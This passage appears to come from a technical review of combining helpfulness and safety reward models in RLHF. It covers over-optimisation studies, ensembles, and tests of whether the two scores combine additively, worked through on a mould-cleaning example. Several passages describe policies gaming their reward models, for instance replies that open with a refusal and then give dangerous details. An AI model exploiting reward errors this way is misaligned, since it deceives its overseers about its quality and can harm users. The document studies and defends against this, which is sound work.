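Under these assumptions, a higher-scoring response is better on average, but by less than the score implies. Over-optimisation is worse, because true quality eventually falls. A bell-curve model can't produce this fall, since error makes up the same share of the score however high the score is. The fall can happen if errors grow as the policy moves away from the responses that the reward model learned from. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how strong optimisation can turn small imperfections in a reward model into systematic exploitation in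 this way.

With two reward models, the sum may also push the policy towards responses that were in neither model's training data, such as a reply that opens with a refusal and then gives dangerous details. A helpfulness dataset may contain few refusals, and a safety dataset may contain few refusals of this kind, but the summed reward still favours such replies.

### Over-optimising several rewards at once

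Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) describe *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, first released in 2023, as the first study of over-optimisation in composite rewards. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of the real reply, and the other measured whether both replies had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. They used an average of other measures of text quality and diversity in place of human ratings.

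They first trained on each reward alone. In both cases, the evaluation score rose and then fell as the reward kept increasing. They call the reward value where the evaluation score peaks the "proxy point". They then fitted a surface to the results to estimate which pair of rewards would give the best evaluation score, and this pair differed from the two separate proxy points. So a developer who measures how far each reward can safely rise on its own can't assume the same limits hold when training on both.

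The researchers then trained the model to stay as close as possible to its starting point while bringing each reward to its proxy point. Like Safe RLHF, their method adjusts the weights during training with Lagrange multipliers. In the version with the best final evaluation score, the multipliers could become negative, so training could push a reward back down after it overshot its proxy point. This version beat ordinary PPO with the best fixed weights from ten trial runs, and it held up better when training lasted three times as long. Setting the proxy points 10% higher or lower made the results worse, as did using the separate proxy points instead of the joint ones.

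These results come from one small model and two rewards, neither of which measured helpfulness or safety. The joint optimum is the peak of a surface fitted to a set of runs, none of which reached it. The method needs access to the true objective, or a good substitute, to find the targets. The researchers saved compute by searching for the targets within a single run, but they warn that the range of sensible targets was small in their task, so the search may have started near a good answer.

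A later paper, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), reimplements the constrained method with a learned reward model instead of rule-based scores. But it uses only one reward model, so it doesn't test whether the safe limits shift when a developer combines several.

### Ensembles and repeated training

Adding scores can also reduce error when the reward models are trained for the same objective. An ensemble averages several such models, and the more independent their errors are, the more accurate the average is. In the illustration above, suppose a developer replaces each reward model with an average of four. If all the errors are independent, the error share of the summed score falls from 33% to 11%. If the errors within each ensemble have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 24%. If the errors within each ensemble are identical, it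 stays at 33%.

Researchers usually test such methods with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains. The gold model labels the comparisons that train smaller reward models. The researchers then train a policy on the smaller models and check whether its gold score rises along with the score from those models.

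Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used this approach to study repeated training. In each of four rounds, they collected new comparisons of the latest policy's responses, retrained the reward model and trained a new policy. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. After the first round, the gold score fell below zero when the policy moved far from its starting point. After four rounds, it stayed positive, although some over-optimisation remained. Most methods improved little after the third round.

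Averaging the reward models from successive rounds gave no significant gain over using the latest one alone. Wolf and colleagues note that the 2023 study of ensembles found the same for averaging in a single round. Averaging the models' parameters, as in WARM, did about as well as averaging their scores. Ensembles and taking the lowest score in the group both helped more with the larger reward models, and by the fourth round both nearly matched the best method, which was to train one reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. *Helping or Herding?* likewise concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

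Starting each round from the original model was the most reliable choice, because policies that had already over-optimised were hard to repair with further training. These experiments all used a single objective. With separate helpfulness and safety reward models, a developer would need both helpfulness and safety labels on responses from the policy trained on the summed reward, because errors in either model now matter on those responses.

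## Using additivity as a test

A developer can test additivity by writing four versions of a reply, one with a piece of helpful content, one with a piece of unsafe content, one with both, and one with neither. People then give each version a single overall rating. If the effects of the two pieces add, the helpful content raises the rating by the same amount whether or not the unsafe content is there. No published study appears to have run this procedure on reward models, but its parts are well established in experimental psychology, measurement theory and decision analysis.

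### Four versions of one reply

Let R(a, b) be the overall rating of a reply, where a is 1 if the reply has the helpful content and b is 1 if it has the unsafe content. The interaction is

I = R(1,1) − R(1,0) − R(0,1) + R(0,0)

The formula gives the amount that the helpful content adds to an unsafe reply, minus the amount it adds to a safe one. All four versions answer the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant C(x) in Bradley–Terry scores cancels out. The formula therefore works with those scores as well as with ratings.

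Suppose a user asks how to remove mould from a bathroom. The helpful content is a clear set of steps, and the unsafe content is a tip to mix bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner, which produces toxic gas. The other versions have general remarks in place of the steps and a harmless tip in place of the dangerous one, with the same length and tone. A hundred people rate each version from 0 to 10, with these invented averages:

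| | Harmless tip | Dangerous tip |
|---|---|---|
| General remarks | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Clear steps | 8.0 | 2.5 |

I = 2.5 − 8.0 − 2.0 + 3.0 = −4.5

Clear steps raise the safe reply's rating by 5 points but the dangerous reply's by only 0.5. An additive score that matched the other three ratings would give 7.0 instead of 2.5 to the reply with both clear steps and the dangerous tip.

If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2, each average has a standard error of 0.2. The interaction combines four averages, so its standard error is √(4 × 0.2²) = 0.4, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −5.3 to −3.7. Measuring an interaction as precisely as the average effect of the clear steps takes four times as many ratings. The interval applies only to this prompt. To generalise, the developer must test many prompts and measure how much the interaction varies between them. If the interactions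 measured on 50 prompts have a standard deviation of 3, the standard error of their average is 0.42.

The raters should give one overall verdict without first scoring helpfulness and safety, because otherwise they may just add the two scores. It also helps to show each rater only one version of a reply, so that the difference between versions doesn't reveal the purpose of the test.

The sum of two reward models can be right even when people's ratings show a non-zero interaction, because the separate scores can contain interactions too. For example, a good helpfulness model might give little credit for clear steps that produce toxic gas. The interaction in w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ is w₁I₁ + w₂I₂, where I₁ and I₂ are the interactions in the separate scores. The developer should therefore also calculate the interaction for the summed score, after fitting it to the rating scale with a straight line. If the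 ratings and the fitted sum both have an interaction of −4.5, the sum has captured how the two kinds of content combine, but if the sum's interaction is zero, it has missed this entirely.

A related test checks the independence assumption that Wang and colleagues needed to combine their transformed scores. Suppose 200 people each judge whether a reply is helpful and whether it is safe. If 70% call it helpful and 60% call it safe, independence predicts that 42% will call it both. If only 32% do, people who find the reply helpful are more likely than others to find it unsafe, and the formula overestimates how many people find it both helpful and safe.

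### Joining two pieces of text

The x + y in the linearity condition could also mean one piece of text followed by another. Perline, Wright and Wainer contrast weight with temperature in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*. The weight of two lumps of clay stuck together is the sum of their separate weights, but temperatures don't add this way, and psychological attributes don't seem to either.

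The harm in a text isn't the sum of the harm in its sentences. One sentence might give a family's address, and another might mention that they are away all August. Each is fairly harmless, but together they would be useful to a burglar. Combining sentences can also reduce harm, as when a warning makes a risky instruction acceptable. Order matters too, although it doesn't affect a sum. "The next tip is a dangerous myth" has a different effect before the tip than at the end of a long reply.

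The obvious test, R(xy) = R(x) + R(y), can also fail for uninteresting reasons. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, and adding 5 to every score adds 5 to the left side and 10 to the right. The joined text is also longer than either piece, and many reward models give longer responses higher scores.

Neutral filler solves both problems. If n is filler of the same length as the piece it replaces, the developer can calculate

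I = R(xy) − R(xn) − R(ny) + R(nn)

Every version now has the same length, and each piece keeps its position. Suppose a safety model gives the all-filler text 2.0, the address with filler 1.8, the holiday dates with filler 1.9 and the full text −3.0. The interaction is −4.7, because the two pieces lower the score by 0.2 and 0.1 separately but by 5.0 together. A system that scored each sentence separately and added up the reductions would give the full text 1.7 and miss nearly all the harm. The same problem arises when a user collects the pieces over several conversation turns, so every version also needs the same earlier turns.

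Filler can accidentally affect the score, for example if it sounds more confident than the text it replaces. Nadaf's software library includes paired examples for measuring how much length, confidence, formatting, flattery and repetition affect a reward model's score. The built-in set is small, and Nadaf recommends that users supply their own.

### Interactions that disappear on another scale

Whether an interaction exists can depend on the units. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. Both are increases of 10 km/h, so there is an interaction when the change is measured in travel time but not when it is measured in speed.

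A product of helpfulness and safety scores behaves in the same way. Suppose the clear steps raise helpfulness h from 0.3 to 0.9, and the dangerous tip lowers safety s from 1.0 to 0.2:

| Version | h · s | log h + log s |
|---|---|---|
| General remarks, harmless tip | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| Clear steps, harmless tip | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| General remarks, dangerous tip | 0.06 | −2.81 |
| Clear steps, dangerous tip | 0.18 | −1.71 |
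| Interaction | −0.48 | 0 |

Both columns rank the four replies identically. Tversky (1967), in *A General Theory of Polynomial Conjoint Measurement*, makes this point about a theory of learning that multiplies three factors. If all the values are positive, the multiplicative theory gives the same order as an additive one.

The −4.5 interaction in the mould example can disappear too. If the developer relabels the ratings 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 8.0 as 0, 2, 3 and 5, their order stays the same, and the interaction becomes 2 − 5 − 0 + 3 = 0. Stretching the bottom of the scale like this might be justified, because people may rate almost any dangerous reply near 2, which leaves little room to show that one is better than another.

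The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus brought the problem to experimenters' attention in 1978. His paper *On interpretation of interactions* argued that a measured result is interesting only if it reflects an underlying quantity, so researchers need to specify how the two are related. If they know only that one rises with the other, they can trust only crossover interactions, in which a factor has opposite effects in the two conditions. Wagenmakers and colleagues found that psychologists were still generally unaware of this 33 years later.

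In the mould example, a crossover would occur if people rated the dangerous reply with clear steps 1.0 instead of 2.5. Clear steps would then raise the safe reply's rating and lower the dangerous one's, perhaps because they make the dangerous advice easier to follow. No relabelling that preserves the order of the ratings can remove that reversal.

A developer can test for a crossover without a rating scale. Suppose 200 people compare the two dangerous versions, and 35% prefer the one with clear steps. The 95% confidence interval is 28% to 42%, so most people probably think the steps make the dangerous reply worse. If a clear majority prefers the version with steps when the reply is safe, the effect of the steps has reversed, which is a crossover.

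The same issue arises in genetics and drug testing. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a paper on gene-environment interactions, shows that any non-linear rescaling of additive data produces a statistically detectable interaction if the dataset is large enough. A significant interaction on a single scale is therefore weak evidence in a large preference dataset. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends using the log-odds scale for measurements with a minimum and a maximum, and reporting results on two or more scales when the right one is uncertain.

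A removable interaction can still matter in RLHF. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the total scores, so rescaling the total without changing that order has no effect. Training with a KL penalty also uses the size of the gaps, because a gap of d multiplies the odds of one response over another by exp(d/β). If the interaction is removable, an additive score can rank the four replies correctly, but the developer may need to apply a curved function to the total before training on it. If there is a crossover, no sum of a score that depends only on the helpful content and a score that depends only on the unsafe content can rank the replies correctly.

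### Conditions on order alone

With more than two levels of each kind of content, an additive score can be impossible even if there are no crossovers. Gérard Debreu (1960) and, independently, R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey (1964) worked out when an ordering alone is enough to construct additive scores. Their theory, conjoint measurement, combines every level of one factor with every level of another, as in the four versions of the reply about mould, instead of joining two objects.

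The simplest condition, single cancellation, rules out crossovers. If clear steps beat general remarks alongside one tip, they must do so alongside every tip. A stricter condition, double cancellation, needs at least three levels of each factor. In this invented example, people rank nine replies from 1 (worst) to 9 (best):

| | Severe danger | Minor danger | No danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little help | 1 | 3 | 5 |
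| Some help | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Full help | 6 | 7 | 9 |

More help and less danger always improve the rank, so there are no crossovers. But suppose each rank came from a sum f(help) + g(danger), where f and g can be any numbers. The table then requires:

f(little) + g(minor) > f(some) + g(severe), because 3 beats 2
f(some) + g(none) > f(full) + g(minor), because 8 beats 7

Adding these inequalities and cancelling f(some) and g(minor), which appear on both sides, gives

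f(little) + g(none) > f(full) + g(severe)

An additive score would therefore rank the safe reply with little help above the severely dangerous reply with full help. The table ranks the safe reply lower, at 5 against 6, so no additive score can produce this ranking, whatever its weights and units.

Perline and colleagues describe how to apply the condition to a larger table. The researcher checks every combination of three rows and three columns. A table with four levels of help and five of danger has 40 of these combinations. The researcher then divides the number of violations by the number of combinations in which the starting inequalities allow a test. Passing is necessary for additivity but doesn't guarantee it, because larger tables have to meet further conditions.

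An alternative is to have a computer search for the order-preserving transformation that brings the data closest to a sum. One such program, MONANOVA, reports the remaining error as "stress":

stress = √( Σ(transformed value − fitted sum)² / Σ(transformed value)² )

A stress of zero means that the transformed data are exactly additive.

Both methods are sensitive to noise. The violation in the table depends on ranks 5 and 6, which could easily swap with different raters. A developer can resample the raters many times and check how often the violation remains. The drug-synergy paper warns that its test of additivity may have limited power on three-by-three grids, so a pass on a table this small is weak evidence of additivity.

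A good average fit can also hide failures in parts of the data. Perline and colleagues tested an additive model on nine yes-or-no items that the United States Board of Parole used to predict whether released prisoners would complete parole. Across 490 people, the overall fit looked good, and only one item fitted poorly. But when the researchers grouped people by total score, six of the nine items were inconsistent across the groups. A reward model could similarly appear additive on average because most prompts are harmless, so the developer should test dangerous and dual-use prompts separately.

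### Choices between gambles

Preferences between gambles can determine the scale of a person's utilities, which rankings alone cannot do. Fishburn proved that if people are indifferent between certain pairs of gambles, their utility for a combination of qualities is the sum of separate utilities for each quality. The result assumes that people maximise expected utility, but it doesn't require the qualities to be numerical, so it can apply to kinds of text. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa made this indifference condition, called additive independence, a standard part of decision analysis.

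For the mould question, the two gambles could be:

| | 50% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | Clear steps, harmless tip | General remarks, dangerous tip |
| Gamble B | Clear steps, dangerous tip | General remarks, harmless tip |

Both gambles give clear steps half the time and the dangerous tip half the time. They differ only in which contents appear together. If utility is additive, people should have no preference between A and B.

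If the original ratings are utilities, A is worth (8.0 + 2.0)/2 = 5.0 and B is worth (2.5 + 3.0)/2 = 2.75. B minus A is −2.25, which is half the interaction. With the relabelled ratings of 0, 2, 3 and 5, both gambles are worth 2.5. The two sets of ratings rank the four replies identically, but the first implies a preference for A and the second implies indifference, so asking people to choose between the gambles can show which set is right.

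This applies to RLHF because a policy is a gamble over responses. A and B could be two language models, where A gives clear steps as often as B does and dangerous tips as often as B does. If one score depends only on the steps and the other only on the tip, any weighted sum of the scores gives both models the same average reward, so it can't represent a developer's preference for one model over the other.

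When additive independence fails, decision analysts often add a product term:

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₁₂u₁u₂

Here u₁ is 1 for clear steps, u₂ is 1 for a harmless tip, and U runs from 0 for the worst version to 1 for the best. The original ratings give k₁ = 0.08, k₂ = 0.17 and k₁₂ = 0.75, so three-quarters of the value comes from having both qualities at once.

The weakness of this test is that people don't reliably maximise expected utility, and their choices can depend on the wording of the gamble. They may find it easier to say which of two models they would rather release, given 1,000 replies from each, than to answer a question about a coin toss.

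### Vetoes and strict priorities

Some developers may want a veto, so that every reply with the dangerous tip scores zero, however helpful it is. In the mould example, both dangerous versions would score 0, while the safe versions would keep their scores of 3 and 8. An additive score f(a) + g(b) can't reproduce these four scores, because the tie between the dangerous versions requires f(1) = f(0), while the gap between the safe versions requires f(1) > f(0).

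OpenAI's product of helpfulness and safety gives severe violations a safety score of zero, so it acts as a veto on them. Taking logarithms doesn't make this product additive, because the logarithm of zero is not a finite number. Tversky's equivalence between products and sums requires positive values for the same reason. If the lowest safety score were 0.001 instead, the product would be additive on a log scale. In noisy data, a developer may be unable to tell a true veto from a very large penalty.

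Under a strict priority for safety, the safer reply always ranks higher, and helpfulness only breaks ties. A large safety weight can produce this ranking if safety has a few fixed levels. For example, if helpfulness ranges from 0 to 1 and safety levels are 0.1 apart, any safety weight above 10 is enough. But no finite weight is enough if safety varies continuously. A weight of 10 fails when the safer reply leads by 0.05 on safety and trails by 1 on helpfulness, and a weight of 1,000 fails when the safety lead is 0.0005.

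Order-based tests can't detect this failure. A strict priority satisfies both single and double cancellation, and a large enough weight on the prioritized score reproduces the ranking of any finite set of test replies. A strict priority violates the Archimedean condition, which requires that no difference be infinitely large compared with another, but finite data can't test that condition directly.

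Developers probably shouldn't give a learned safety score strict priority over helpfulness. If two harmless replies have safety scores of 0.981 and 0.980, the difference is probably noise, yet it would override any difference in helpfulness. Vetoing only replies that score below a threshold avoids this for clearly safe replies, though errors near the threshold still matter.

### False passes and false alarms

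A score can pass every test of additivity and still favour dangerous replies. Suppose the ratings in the mould example came from a reward model and were:

| | Harmless tip | Dangerous tip |
|---|---|---|
| General remarks | 3 | 1 |
| Clear steps | 9 | 7 |

The interaction is 7 − 9 − 1 + 3 = 0, so the scores are additive. But the dangerous reply with clear steps scores 7, well above the 3 for the safe but vague reply, because the penalty for danger is too small.

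Two models that both miss the same danger will also pass the test. If neither the helpfulness model nor the safety model has learned that the two cleaners produce toxic gas, the dangerous tip changes neither score, so the interaction is zero in both and in their sum. A jointly trained model or an AI judge that learned from similar data may miss the danger as well. The developer therefore has to check the direct effect of the unsafe content as well as the interaction, with help from people who know why the content is unsafe. The test still covers only the harms that someone thought to include. Nadaf's library has a "distortion index" that estimates how well a set of test examples covers each quality on a list, but the user has to supply the list.

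Averaging can also hide a failure of additivity. If the interaction is +3 on half the prompts and −3 on the other half, the mean is zero.

A false alarm is just as possible. The product in the earlier table has an interaction of −0.48 because clear steps add less to the score when the tip is dangerous, as its designers would want. A developer who treated the non-zero result as a fault and switched to a sum would again let helpfulness compensate for danger at a constant rate. Noisy labels, a rating scale that is too short and versions of unequal length can also produce an interaction, even when people's underlying preferences are additive.

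### What to inspect when the sum fails

A mismatch is most useful for narrowing down where a problem arises. Errors in the scores carry over into the policy, so it makes sense to test the stages in order:

| What does not match | What to inspect |
|---|---|
| The summed score and people's ranking, although the interactions agree | Weights, units and label noise |
| The interaction in people's ratings and in the summed score | The rating scale, then crossovers, then whether the training data combine both kinds of content |
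| The interaction in people's ratings and in a jointly trained model | The mixture of training data, then the features that the objectives share |
| The best policy for the sum and the combined separate policies | The KL penalty, the reference policy and prompts on which the separate policies disagree |
| The trained policy and the best policy for the sum | Each reward's own curve during training, the normalisation and the clipping |

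The problem in the second row often has a practical fix. If the training data rarely combine both kinds of content, adding comparisons between all four versions would let at least one of the models learn how the two interact.

For a jointly trained model, the matched replies measure the interaction directly, while retention and the angle between objectives do not. A researcher can also copy activations from one version into another to see which components change the score. Nadaf suggests that a component's contribution is a poor guide to its causal effect, because other pathways may compensate when the component changes. For the same reason, switching off one component at a time may miss an important one, and switching off a larger group can reveal more. When Tanwar and Anatasova switched off the neurons they associated with harmlessness in their harmlessness models, accuracy fell by an average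 of 12 points on harmlessness tasks and rose slightly on helpfulness tasks.

A mismatch at the policy stage is not always a fault, because the highest penalised values need not add. On prompts with a large negative gap, no single policy can do well on both objectives, so the developer has to choose a trade-off.

During training, the total reward can rise while one of its components falls, as accuracy did in the mathematics experiments. Plotting each reward separately would show this, but not whether the rewards are still valid. To check that they are, the developer can rebuild the four versions from the trained policy's responses and collect new ratings.
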